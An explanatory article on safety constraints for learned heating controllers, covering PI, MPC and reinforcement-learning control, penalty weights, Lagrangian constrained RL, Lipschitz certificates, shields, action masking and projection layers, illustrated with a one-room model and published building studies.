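# Safety layers for learned heating controllers, and whether they carry over to other AI systems

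## What does a learned heating controller do, and which limits must it keep?

A heating controller is a device or program that decides how much heat a building receives. In most buildings it follows a rule written by an engineer. A learned controller follows a rule, usually a neural network, that a computer fitted to data or found by trial and error. It can improve energy use by taking account of the weather forecast, the price of electricity and the hours when people are at home, and heating at the cheapest time that still keeps the rooms warm. But its training rewards good results on average and does not guarantee them in any particular hour. Engineers therefore train the controller under constraints or add a safety layer, which is a fixed, non-learned component that checks each action before it reaches the equipment and changes it if necessary.

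How much the safety layer must do depends on where the learned controller sits in the heating system and which limits the equipment already enforces.

### The heating loop

A sensor measures the room temperature. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and adjusts a device such as a radiator valve or a heat pump. A heat pump uses an electric compressor to move heat from the outside air into the building's heating water. The room warms or cools, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats.

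The simplest controller is the on/off thermostat. It switches the heat on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one, and the gap between the two is the deadband. A narrower deadband gives a steadier room but more switching, and so more wear, as Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, explain. A proportional controller avoids the switching by setting the heat in proportion to the error, the distance from the set point. It never quite arrives, though, because on a cold day the room needs extra heat and only a remaining error produces any. The proportional-integral (PI) controller cures this with a second term that adds up the error over time:

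heat command = K × (error + accumulated error ÷ T)

Here K sets how strongly the controller reacts, and T sets how quickly the accumulated error affects its output. Most heating and cooling loops use at least these two parameters.

Even a PI loop can perform badly when something outside it changes. If the loop stays active while the plant is shut down for the night, the accumulated error grows for hours. In a simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, a room controlled this way overshot its set point by more than 6 K after the morning restart. The usual remedy is to disable the controller while the plant is off.

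In larger buildings, a building management system collects readings, runs schedules and sends set points to the individual control loops. A learned controller can attach at either level. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) lists 12 trials of supervisory control in homes. In some, the controller set equipment speeds or on/off states directly, and in others it set only target temperatures or flows. Setting only targets leaves the PI loop and the machine's own protections in place, and is often the only option. According to ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, heat pumps typically run on the manufacturer's packaged controls, which accept set points from outside but may not accept direct compressor commands, because a wrong command could damage the machine.

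### Rules, plans and trial and error

Rule-based control is a schedule with some if-then conditions. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a test facility that keeps its zones at 21 °C from 7:00 to 22:00 and lowers the heating set point to about 15.6 °C overnight. Such a rule doesn't respond to tomorrow's weather unless an engineer included a condition for it.

Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly uses a model of the building to optimise a heating plan. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, built an MPC controller for a simulated house. Every 15 minutes it estimates the temperatures of the room air, building mass, walls, floor and heat-pump condenser, searches for the cheapest heating plan for the next 24 hours, and carries out only the first 15 minutes of that plan before planning again from new measurements.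 Each round took about four seconds of computing.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Three definitions fix the task. The state is what the controller observes: for the learners in the same study, 27 numbers, including the distance to each edge of the permitted temperature range, the time, the previous command and forecasts of the weather. The action is the compressor's output, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The reward after each step is

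reward = −(energy used) − w × (degrees outside the permitted range)

where the weight w sets how many units of energy one degree of discomfort is worth. Training took 1.2 million quarter-hour steps, which amounts to some 34 years of heating, so it happened in simulation. The finished network then chose an action in 22 microseconds. In this version of the task the permitted range enters the training only as a price.

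### A room in one equation

Much of the reasoning about limits needs only one room and one line of arithmetic:

next temperature = temperature + (heat supplied − heat lost) × step ÷ heat capacity

An example room loses 0.2 kW of heat for each degree it is warmer than the outside air. Its heat capacity is 10 kWh per K, so 10 kWh of heat warms it by one degree. Its heat pump supplies at most 8 kW, the controller decides once an hour, and the temperature should not fall below 20 °C.

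Suppose the room is at 20.5 °C and it is 0 °C outside. The room loses 0.2 × 20.5 = 4.1 kW. With the heat pump off, the temperature after an hour is 20.5 − 4.1 ÷ 10 = 20.09 °C, still within the limit. A second hour off brings it to 19.69 °C. Running the heat pump at full power for the first hour would instead have brought the room to 20.89 °C.

Heat capacity divided by heat loss, 10 ÷ 0.2, gives 50 hours. This is the room's time constant, the time it takes to complete about 63% of its response to a sudden, lasting change. With the heating off and 0 °C outside, the room would cool from 20 °C to roughly 7 °C in 50 hours. Because the room responds slowly, one bad decision moves the temperature by only a few tenths of a degree, but mistakes also take a long time to correct. If the controller has let the room drift down to 18 °C, full power needs five hours to bring it back above 20 °C. If the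 controller doesn't respond to the cold until people are awake, the room will stay too cold for them that morning.

The equation is a simplified form of one that researchers use. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) calls its version standard in residential thermal scheduling. In that version, the next indoor temperature is a weighted average of the current indoor and outdoor temperatures, plus the effect of the heat pump. For the room above, the weights are 0.98 for the indoor temperature and 0.02 for the outdoor temperature. The room's equation leaves out sunshine, the occupants' body heat, and the heat that a floor or radiator keeps releasing after the pump stops.

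To compare controllers realistically, researchers use BOPTEST, the Building Optimization Testing Framework, a public set of detailed simulated buildings. In *Building optimization testing framework (BOPTEST) for simulation-based benchmarking of control strategies*, Blum, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) explain that they built it because published controllers were nearly impossible to compare, since each team tested on its own building against its own baseline. The choice of baseline alone can decide the result; they cite a study in which the same good control practice saved up to 67% of energy against poor practice and 12 to 14% against average practice. BOPTEST supplies a working baseline controller for every building, lets an outside program overwrite either set points or low-level commands, and computes the same performance figures for every controller. One building that recurs in heating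 research is a house in Brussels for a family of five. IBPSA's *Test Cases*, the documentation from the building-simulation association behind BOPTEST, describes it as a single 12 by 16 metre zone with floor heating and a 15 kW air-to-water heat pump. Liebeskind and colleagues used this house in their study.

### Comfort limits

A comfort band is the range of indoor temperatures that the controller is supposed to maintain, which may not match what the occupants want. It is commonly narrow while people are home and wider while they are out. In the Brussels house, Liebeskind and colleagues centred the band on 22.5 °C and varied its width from test to test, from 0.5 to 3 K either side during occupied hours and from 3 to 10 K otherwise.

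Failure is usually measured in Kelvin-hours (K h), the number of degrees outside the band multiplied by the number of hours. With a lower limit of 20 °C, three hours at 19 °C, one hour at 17 °C and thirty hours at 19.9 °C all count as 3 K h, though hardly anyone would notice the last. IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*, which defines the BOPTEST figures, also averages over the zones of a building, so 8 K h in one cold bedroom of a four-zone house appears as 2 K h per zone. A low total suggests that the building as a whole stayed close to the band, but it is weak evidence about the worst hour or the worst room.

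Kelvin-hours do reflect slow heating. Over two-week tests, the house's PI baseline accumulated an average of 59 K h, half of it within two hours of a change in the band. The PI controller had no forecast of the band, so it started heating for the occupied hours only after they had begun.

### Equipment limits

Compressors wear out mainly from starting and stopping, so engineers set minimum running and resting times. *An Online Machine Learning Multi-resolution Optimization Framework for Energy System Design* (2026) uses minimums of 30 minutes on and 10 minutes off for a heat pump, based on engineering judgment. *Holding the Cold* (2026) applies a similar minimum on-time to industrial refrigeration. Some limits also restrict how fast power can change. *Quantifying the power grid hosting capacity gained by coordinating distributed solar* (2026) assumes that a heat pump's power may change by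 at most 30% of its rating between five-minute steps. Water temperature also needs limits, because return water below about 60 °C in a conventional boiler lets flue gas condense and corrode the metal, and a concrete floor with heating pipes inside can crack if it warms too fast.

These limits conflict with comfort. For compressors that switch on and off, ASHRAE states that any reduction in the temperature swing comes with more frequent cycling. A reward that counts only comfort and energy does not penalize a learned controller for the extra cycling.

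Charging a learned controller for wear does not reliably prevent frequent compressor starts either. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) charged two learners 1.33 cents per start, based on a €2,000 replacement spread over 150,000 starts. They trained both on the same simplified model and tested them on the Brussels house. In the coldest fortnight, one learner never stopped the compressor. The other started it 4.3 times a day, against 1.1 for the baseline, at a total charge of under six cents a day. The first learner's result is weaker than it looks, because the test counted the compressor as running at anything above 0.1% of capacity, while real variable-speed machines need roughly 10 to 20% to run stably. BOPTEST's core indicators would not have shown the second learner's frequent starts, because they cover discomfort, energy, cost, emissions, air quality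 and computing time, but not compressor starts.

### Limits that protect health and the building

Breaking some limits can cause damage that outweighs any energy saving. Water can freeze in pipes and heating coils and burst them, so ASHRAE advises keeping an empty building at around 13 to 16 °C on winter nights. Where floors or panels also cool the room, their surfaces must stay above the dew point, the temperature below which moisture from the air condenses on them.

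A controller that also heats water for taps and showers must keep it hot enough to control *Legionella*, a bacterium that multiplies in lukewarm water and causes severe pneumonia when people inhale the spray. *Hot and cold water systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, calls for storing hot water at 60 °C or more and for the water to reach at least 50 °C at the outlet within a minute (55 °C in healthcare premises). Heat pumps and condensing boilers are more efficient at lower water temperatures, so rewarding a learned controller for saving energy pushes it towards the dangerous range, and room thermometers would not detect the change.

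### What the equipment already enforces

Interlocks enforce many of the most serious limits, regardless of what the controller does. An interlock prevents one process from running unless another is in a certain state. *Software vs. Hardwired Interlocks* (Ryan, 2025) distinguishes hardwired interlocks, in which an electrical relay cuts the power, from software interlocks, in which a processor has to read a signal, evaluate it and send a command. Hardwired interlocks are more reliable but can only switch things on or off.

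Boilers usually leave the factory with cut-outs for flame failure and excessive temperature. Heat pumps come with built-in controls for compressor cycling. Air-handling units often have a freezestat, a long sensing tube that can stop the fan when any short section of it falls to about 3 °C. Minimum hot-water temperatures, dew-point control and limits on how fast a floor may warm are more often stored in settings or control software, where a new controller with enough access could overwrite them. The comfort band generally has no interlock to enforce it.

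These arrangements are easy to confuse. Ryan investigated a building whose contractor had just replaced the control system. In the first cold snap, the freezestat tripped and stopped the supply fan, as it was wired to do. A second interlock should then have closed the outdoor-air damper, but it existed only as software, and the contractor, who believed it was hardwired, had not programmed it. The damper stayed open on its daily schedule, an intake fan kept blowing freezing air over a cooling coil, and the coil burst, causing nearly $20,000 of damage. The new system did not involve learning, but anyone who replaces an old controller with a learned one faces the same question of which protections are hardwired and which existed only in the old system's software.

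### Hard and soft constraints

A designer can hand a limit to a controller in two forms. A soft constraint charges for violations and lets the controller trade them against energy:

minimise the sum of (energy + w × violation)

A hard constraint is meant to hold at every step, whatever it costs:

minimise the sum of energy, subject to violation = 0 at every step

In the one-room model, the best policy depends heavily on w. Keeping the room at 19 °C instead of 20 °C saves 0.2 kWh of heat and adds 1 K h of discomfort every hour. If w is below 0.2 kWh per K h, the saving outweighs the added discomfort in the formula, and the same holds for each further degree. In a long cold spell, the best policy under the formula is then not to heat at all. Liebeskind and colleagues saw this happen in the Brussels house, where the controllers with the lowest weights left the heating off, as the formula required,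 and accumulated 2,390 K h of discomfort in two weeks.

A soft constraint is reasonable for comfort, where a slightly cool hour is tolerable, but poorly suited to preventing freezing and *Legionella*. Even a hard constraint can be violated. When Liebeskind and colleagues specified the comfort band as a hard limit for MPC, the controller still left 4.3 K h of violation, down from 6.5 K h under the largest soft weight they compared it with, and used 7% more energy. Some violation was unavoidable because a test could begin with the house already outside the band and the house had no cooling. They therefore had to implement the hard limit as a very large weight, which keeps the violation small when it cannot be zero.

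Cold weather can also make the limit impossible to keep in the one-room model. At −20 °C outside, holding the room at 20 °C takes the full 8 kW of heating. At −25 °C it would take 9 kW, so a room that starts at 20 °C falls below the limit whatever the controller does. Engineers call such a situation infeasible. If the controller had warmed the room to 22 °C beforehand, it would stay above the limit for another 16 hours, so whether a hard limit can be kept at night may depend on what the controller did that afternoon. The definition of a hard constraint doesn't cover the infeasible case, so the designer has to specify separately what the controller should do then.

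## Can a heating controller be trained to stay within its limits?

Training can make violations of the comfort band small and infrequent, but no method researchers have tried on heating guarantees that the temperature will stay within the band at every step in a real house. The training methods all penalize violations, and they differ mainly in whether the designer or the training algorithm sets the size of the penalty.

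### The price of discomfort

The most common method is the weighted penalty, the soft constraint with weight w. The designer has to fix w before training, and the right value depends on the limit's shadow price, the energy it takes to remove one more unit of violation. In the one-room model, the shadow price is 0.2 kWh per K h. The best policy stays within the limit if w is above this value and violates it if w is below.

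Choosing the weight is difficult because the shadow price varies from building to building. A draughty room that loses 0.4 kW per degree has a shadow price of 0.4 kWh per K h. A weight of 0.3 would keep the original room warm but leave the draughty one unheated.

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, measured this effect in the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one controller has to run buildings it has never seen. They gave the same MPC controller the comfort band either as a hard limit or as a penalty, and scored both versions on comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions. On the 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight was 10,000 watts per degree, which scored 0.2% better than the hard limit. On 48 unseen buildings, the same weight scored 3.9% worse, with no loss in Atlanta or Singapore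 and an 11.6% loss in Phoenix. A weight of 3,000 scored only 7.5% worse than the hard limit on the training scenarios, but 379% worse on the new buildings, where the controller sacrificed comfort almost everywhere.

A penalty weight of 100,000 matched the hard limit on both sets of buildings, so an optimiser such as MPC can use a very large weight. A large weight tends to reduce a learned controller's performance more. In *Building Demand Response Control Through Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear Policies*, Sanchez and Cai (2025) trained proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, to cool a simulated 100 m² office for a month under a tariff that nearly triples in the afternoon. With a weight of 0.01, PPO cut the electricity bill by 26.2% compared with an MPC controller that minimised energy, but its temperature violations totalled about 39 K h. With a weight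 of 10, the violations fell to about 0.1 K h and the saving fell to 8.4%.

A high enough penalty weight doesn't ensure that the learner will find the right policy. The comfort weight in the competition's score is about four times the shadow price that Chen and colleagues estimated on the training scenarios, so a controller scores better by staying within the comfort band, but PPO trained on that score did not learn to do so. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) also points out that penalties don't guarantee strict compliance even when the designer has found good coefficients.

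### A bound on total violation

Constrained RL takes the violation out of the reward and gives it a limit of its own. Researchers write the task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). This is the usual RL task of states, actions and rewards, plus a cost for each step, here the degrees outside the band, and a bound d on the total cost:

maximise the expected value of Σ γᵏ × rₖ

subject to: the expected value of Σ γ_cᵏ × cₖ ≤ d

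Here rₖ is the reward at step k, which is now just minus the energy used, and cₖ is the violation at that step. The discount factors γ and γ_c are slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. The expected value is an average over everything random, such as the weather and the starting temperature of each run.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the bound back into a price. It combines the two lines above into one quantity:

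L = expected reward − λ × (expected violation − d)

The multiplier λ does the work of the weight w, but the training adjusts it. Each round first changes the controller so as to raise L at the current λ, and then changes λ according to how much the controller violated the band:

new λ = λ + η × (estimated violation − d), kept between 0 and λ_max

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment. If d is 5 K h and the controller is running at 12 K h, the penalty for violations rises in the next round. If it is running at 3 K h, the penalty falls. The designer therefore states how much discomfort is tolerable and doesn't have to guess the right penalty. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method is certain to reach the best permitted policy in the limit of infinite data. Real training runs stop well short of that limit.

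The bound has a more basic weakness that more data would not fix. It applies to an average of totals, so a controller can meet it despite a bad night. Suppose the bound is 14 K h per fortnight. Because this is a total, it allows two hours at 7 K below the limit. Because it is averaged, a controller can also meet it by staying within the band for nine mild fortnights and accumulating 140 K h in a severe one. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) identifies averaging over starting states as the reason a policy can satisfy a CMDP and still be unsafe from some of those states. Discounting distorts the total further. Liebeskind and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per quarter-hour in their Brussels house, so a violation one day ahead counted for 38% as much as an immediate one.

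The alternative is a state-wise constraint, which limits the violation at every step of every run. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) separates methods that aim to satisfy such a constraint once training has finished from methods that satisfy it throughout training. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) states that hard limits cannot be guaranteed during training without prior knowledge of how the system behaves. A heating controller that trains in simulation can violate the band there without harming anyone, but the lack of prior knowledge becomes a problem again when the controller moves to a house that differs from the simulator.

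Setting d to zero turns the constraint in a CMDP into a state-wise one, but only works if some policy can achieve zero violation. Violations cannot be negative, so if their expected total is zero, no step can contain one. Suppose the one-room model starts a run at 18 °C with 0 °C outside. Even at full power, it accumulates about 3.7 K h of violation before it passes 20 °C, counting the temperature at the end of each hour. If some runs start like this, every policy has a positive expected violation, and the update raises λ in every round.

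### Barriers and cautious updates

Two groups have tried other ways of training under a bound. Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, used a log barrier, which charges the learner for coming close to the bound as well as for exceeding it. If z is the estimated violation minus the bound, z is negative while the bound holds, and the charge is

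−(1/μ) × log(−z)

The logarithmic barrier is small when the controller is well inside the bound and grows steeply as z approaches zero. The logarithm is undefined for positive z, where the controller is beyond the bound, and an untrained controller may well start there. The smoothed barrier therefore continues as a straight line with slope μ from a point just inside the bound, so beyond the bound it acts as an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight.

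Frison, Gölzhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Predictive Controller for Residential Heat Pumps*, summarise the benchmark results as better constraint satisfaction and performance than baseline algorithms, including MPC. Lilli Frison is an author of both papers, so the summary is not independent. In their own season-long trial in a real house, she and her colleagues used a predictive optimiser that minimised a weighted sum of discomfort and energy.

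Sanchez and Cai used constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in their simulated office. At each update, CPO looks for the change to the controller that gains the most reward while keeping the predicted total violation below d and the new controller close to the old one. If no change meets both conditions, CPO makes one that reduces the violation, without regard to reward.

| Learner in the simulated office | Saving on the electricity bill | Violation over a month |
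|---|---|---|
| PPO, weight 0.01 | 26.2% | 38.9 K h |
| PPO, weight 1 | 9.0% | 1.4 K h |
| PPO, weight 10 | 8.4% | 0.1 K h |
| CPO, neural network | 12.3% | 1.1 K h |
| CPO, linear policy | 16.1% | 0.3 K h |

The linear policy, which computes its decision from a weighted sum of the observations, did best. PPO with a weight of 10 had less violation, but the linear policy saved about twice as much for a small difference in comfort. It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the constraint, because Sanchez and Cai did not train PPO with a linear policy. With neural networks, CPO saved 12.3% and PPO saved 9.0%, but CPO's savings ranged from 11% to 20% depending on the random seed used in training. These savings are only in money. The linear policy cooled the office in advance at the cheap rate and used 30% more electricity than the energy-minimising reference.

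CPO training also became unstable when the bound was zero, because the algorithm used its updates to reduce violations and stopped improving the cost. Setting the bound slightly above zero prevented this.

### Twelve weights and a multiplier in one house

Until recently it was hard to tell whether constrained training itself made a difference, because studies comparing controllers usually changed the algorithm and the treatment of comfort together. Liebeskind and colleagues separated the two in the BOPTEST house in Brussels. They tested soft and hard versions of MPC and two RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). They ran each soft version at twelve weights on comfort violations, from 0.02 to 2, where a weight of 1 means that one K h of violation counts as much as 4 kWh of electricity for the whole house. The hard version of MPC used a weight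 of 1,000, while those of SAC and DDPG used the Lagrangian method with d = 0 and a ceiling of 100 on the multiplier.

They trained every learner five times from different random seeds and tuned each algorithm separately for each weight. The results below are averages over three two-week tests outside the summer, with standard deviations over the five seeds.

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Violation (K h) |
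|---|---|---|
| PI baseline | 2.50 | 59.06 |
| MPC, soft, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.47 |
| SAC, soft, w = 2 | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 13.06 ± 5.86 |
| DDPG, soft, w = 2 | 2.13 ± 0.03 | 14.29 ± 6.55 |
| SAC, soft, w = 100 | 3.10 ± 0.06 | 3.80 ± 0.29 |
| DDPG, soft, w = 100 | 2.83 ± 0.10 | 5.17 ± 0.39 |
| MPC, hard | 2.30 | 4.34 |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 2.81 ± 0.03 | 7.49 ± 3.31 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian | 2.76 ± 0.10 | 12.65 ± 6.02 |

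Among the soft controllers, the weight mattered more than the algorithm. At a weight of 2, the three algorithms were within 2% of each other. Energy use changed most between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. Within that range, avoiding one more K h took at most about 0.6 kWh across the 192 m² house. Moving from a weight of 2 to the hard version took much more energy per K h avoided, about 13 kWh for MPC, 25 kWh for SAC and 75 kWh for DDPG.

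None of the hard controllers stayed within the band. In all ten Lagrangian runs, the multiplier ended at its ceiling of 100 while the estimated violation was still positive. As in the one-room example, this happened because some runs started outside the band in a house without cooling. With d = 0, the multiplier could only rise, so the hard constraint that Liebeskind and colleagues had set up ended as a soft constraint with a weight of 100.

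The extra energy the Lagrangian learners used, about 30% more than the same algorithms at a weight of 2, therefore depends on where the designer put the ceiling and isn't what hard constraints require in general. The corresponding choice in MPC is the weight, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 changed energy use by only 0.7%. The Lagrangian learners also used 11 to 13% more energy than the PI baseline, though they kept the house far closer to the band. They therefore lost the energy saving that is the usual reason for installing a learned controller.

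Adjusting the multiplier during training gave worse comfort than fixing the weight at 100. SAC left 3.80 K h of violation with the fixed weight and 7.49 K h with the multiplier, while DDPG left 5.17 and 12.65 K h. The fixed-weight learners also varied much less from seed to seed. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Liebeskind and colleagues chose the fixed-weight learners' settings using a score that multiplied violations by 100. For the Lagrangian learners, they chose the settings that used the least energy while keeping violation no higher than the PI baseline's, which was a very loose limit. A stricter limit might have narrowed the gap.

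The Lagrangian method did better when its bound was achievable. Chen and colleagues gave it a small positive bound, and after three million training steps it had overtaken a learner with a model-based layer that corrected its actions as it ran. The fixed-penalty learner still had not learned to keep the temperature within the band. This comparison rests on two training runs per method and four test scenarios. A positive bound lets the multiplier settle, but it also changes the task, because the designer now allows the controller a set number of Kelvin-hours outside the band instead of requiring it to stay inside at every step.

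The Brussels results come from one house in one climate, under favourable conditions. MPC and the learners received exact forecasts (the PI baseline used none), and Liebeskind and colleagues warn that forecast errors may affect the hard and soft versions differently. MPC also had advantages over the learners. The researchers fitted its model to the same simulator it then controlled, it received forecasts of the heat from occupants and appliances, and it estimated the temperatures of the floor and walls. The learners had neither those forecasts nor any past measurements. The study is therefore good evidence of how a weight or multiplier affects a given controller, but weaker evidence that MPC would beat a learner in a real house.

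### Certificates after training

An engineer can try to prove that a trained controller stays within its limits, rather than rely on the training to ensure it. One approach uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can multiply the difference between two inputs. If similar situations always lead to similar outcomes, checking a finite number of recorded situations can show that the limits also hold in all the situations between them.

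In the one-room model the argument takes a few lines. Suppose an engineer has recorded what the controller does at every 0.1 K of indoor temperature across the whole band, and at every 1 K of outdoor temperature across the range that the certificate is meant to cover. Any new situation then lies within 0.05 K indoors and 0.5 K outdoors of a recorded one. A difference of 1 K indoors changes the next temperature by 0.98 K, a difference of 1 K outdoors changes it by 0.02 K, and a difference of 1 kW in heating changes it by 0.1 K. If the controller changes its heating by at most 2 kW for each degree indoors, the next temperature differs from the recorded one by at most

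0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.069 K

If every recorded next temperature is at least 0.07 K inside the band, a room that starts at any temperature in the band will still be in it after the next step. The same holds for each step after that, so the room's temperature never leaves the band.

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) applied this argument to a simulated test site in Morocco with eight heated and cooled zones and a temperature band of 20 to 26 °C. They computed the neural network's constant from its weights and estimated the building's constants from simulated runs. The resulting buffer, which corresponds to the 0.069 K above, was 0.997 K. They subtracted it from half the width of the band, 3 K, and reported a certified margin of 2.003 K.

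The same paper reports that a PPO controller had at least one zone outside the band in 15.4% of time steps, or about 1,350 hours a year, compared with 46.6% of time steps for the rule-based baseline. That controller cannot have a valid certificate, because the theorem would then rule out any violation once the zones had started inside the band. The certificate is for a different PPO controller, which Ziadi and colleagues retrained with 99% of the weight on comfort. It kept all zones between 20 and 26 °C for the simulated year, but they give no energy figure for it. The paper's conclusion nevertheless presents the reduction in violations and the certified margin together, as achievements of PPO. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues ask anyone certifying a learned controller to declare the permitted range and to report violations in the same terms as the guarantee. The reported violations and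 the guarantee would also need to be for the same controller.

The proof has gaps even for the retrained controller. The theorem requires every recorded next temperature to be inside the band by at least the buffer, or between about 21 and 25 °C. Ziadi and colleagues report only that the temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, which is a weaker condition.

The theorem also requires recorded situations close to every possible one, including those near the edges of the band. Ziadi and colleagues measured this by the largest distance from any recorded point to its nearest neighbour, which was about 0.01 K for the zone temperatures. But this distance can be small even when most of the band is empty. For example, a hundred readings between 22 and 23 °C may all have near neighbours, but none of them is close to 20.2 °C. If the records come from the controller's own year of operation, the two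 requirements conflict, because a controller that always stays between 21 and 25 °C produces no records near 20 or 26 °C.

The building's constants are uncertain too. The theorem needs upper bounds, but Ziadi and colleagues used the largest ratio they found in a finite set of simulated runs. A pair of situations outside that set could have a larger ratio. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) expresses a more general doubt that anyone can obtain Lipschitz constants tight enough to be useful when the dynamics are unknown.

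Closing these gaps would give a proof only about the simulation, which uses idealised equipment curves, a typical weather year and occupants who keep to a fixed timetable. The proof would not cover a week hotter than any in the data, or a house full of guests.

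## How does a safety layer decide which actions to change?

Most safety layers check a proposed action by predicting its effect on the building. This prediction requires a constraint model, which is a set of assumptions about how actions affect the quantities that must stay within limits. The layers' guarantees don't depend on what the controller has learned, so engineers can retrain it without redoing the proof.

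Suppose it is −5 °C outside and 20.5 °C inside the example room, and the learned controller proposes switching the heat pump off. The room loses 5.1 kW, so it would cool to 19.99 °C after an hour, just below the limit of 20 °C. One kilowatt for one hour warms the room by 0.1 K, so the smallest correction that keeps it at the limit is 0.1 kW of heat. Some designs make this correction, while others supply much more heat because they look further ahead or don't search for the smallest change.

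The simplest layers apply fixed limits and use no model. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a layer, used in an occupied house, that prohibited thermostat set points below 17 °C. A limit like this keeps the room warm enough only while the heating can deliver the set point.

To guarantee more, a layer has to check where an action leads. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) count an action as verified if every state it could lead to is within the limits and also has a verified action. By induction, a system that starts in a state with a verified action will always have another. This assumes that the model covers everything the real system might do. Many layers check only that the next states are within the limits, which is enough for the room at −5 °C but fails in a severe cold spell.

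### Shields computed in advance

A shield's lookahead is all computed before the controller runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

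The designer first writes these requirements in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step":

G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps, and a matching line applies the same rule to opening. The designer then supplies an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the tank. It has a finite number of states and includes every change in level the real tank could make.

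An algorithm uses the rule and the abstraction to build a game between the controller, which sets the valve, and the environment, which can pick any flows within the stated ranges. The algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and removes those from which the environment could force a violation. Removing these may leave other states without a safe move, so the algorithm repeats the step until there are no more states to remove. The shield permits only actions that lead to one of the remaining states.

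The tank's game has 602 states, and the computer produced the shield in less than a second. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres.

The same planning applies to a heat pump with a minimum off time. At −5 °C outside, the example room can go without heat for one hour if it starts at 20.51 °C or above. If the pump must stay off for at least two hours, the shield must prevent it from being switched off when the room is below 21.03 °C.

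Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield enforces the rule and interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some behaviour allowed by the abstraction could then lead to a violation. Both properties depend on the abstraction. If the real system does something the abstraction excludes, this counts as a win for the controller in the game, because no shield could have been designed to allow for it. In the tank example, any such behaviour leads to a single state from which the controller always wins, so the shield no longer forbids any action once it has detected that behaviour.

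The main limit in practice is the size of the game. A shield for the example room might divide the indoor temperature into 51 steps of 0.1 K and the outdoor temperature into 36 steps of 1 K. That gives 1,836 combinations, not counting the hours since the pump last switched. Adding a second room makes the game at least 51 times larger. Krasowski and colleagues think the method can be applied only to small, discrete sets of states.

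### Before or after the learner chooses

The designer can place a shield after the learned controller, where it replaces unsafe actions, or before it, where it supplies a list of safe ones. A shield placed after the controller works even when nobody can retrain the network. The controller can also rank several actions by preference, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

Action masking restricts the choice beforehand. Suppose a network gives a 60% probability to switching the heating off and 10% each to running it at 2, 4, 6 and 8 kW. At −5 °C outside and 20.5 °C inside, the mask sets the probability of switching off to zero and scales the others up to 25% each. The controller is then as likely to choose full power as 2 kW, so the network should train with the mask in place to learn which of the remaining levels is best. *Towards Safe Model-Free Building Energy Management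 using Masked Reinforcement Learning* applies masking during training to a building with heating, cooling and a battery, and reports costs 6% lower than with a rule-based controller.

Masking is harder when the command can take any value. Krasowski and colleagues propose scaling the full range of commands down to fit the safe range, but their formula requires both ranges to have the same midpoint, which is 4 kW in the example room. The safe range there is 0.1 to 8 kW, so the controller could use only 0.1 to 7.9 kW and would lose the top 0.1 kW for no safety reason. If the room needed more than 4 kW, no safe range would have the required midpoint.

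### Projection to the nearest allowed action

Projection replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. For the example room, with T the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature and q the heat supplied in kilowatts, the layer solves this problem every hour:

minimise (q − q_learned)²

subject to: 0.98 × T + 0.02 × T_out + 0.1 × q ≥ 20 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 8

The left side of the first limit is the room's next temperature. If the learned controller proposes 0 kW, the layer raises it to 0.1 kW. If the controller proposes 3 kW, the layer changes nothing.

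With a single command, the layer raises a proposal that is too low to the lowest safe value. When several commands share a limit, it solves a quadratic program, which minimises the squared distance from the proposal subject to linear limits. Standard software does this quickly. Suppose two rooms share an 8 kW heat pump and the learned controller proposes 6 and 5 kW. The nearest allowed pair is 4.5 and 3.5 kW. If the second room needs at least 4 kW to stay warm, the nearest allowed pair is 4 and 4 kW.

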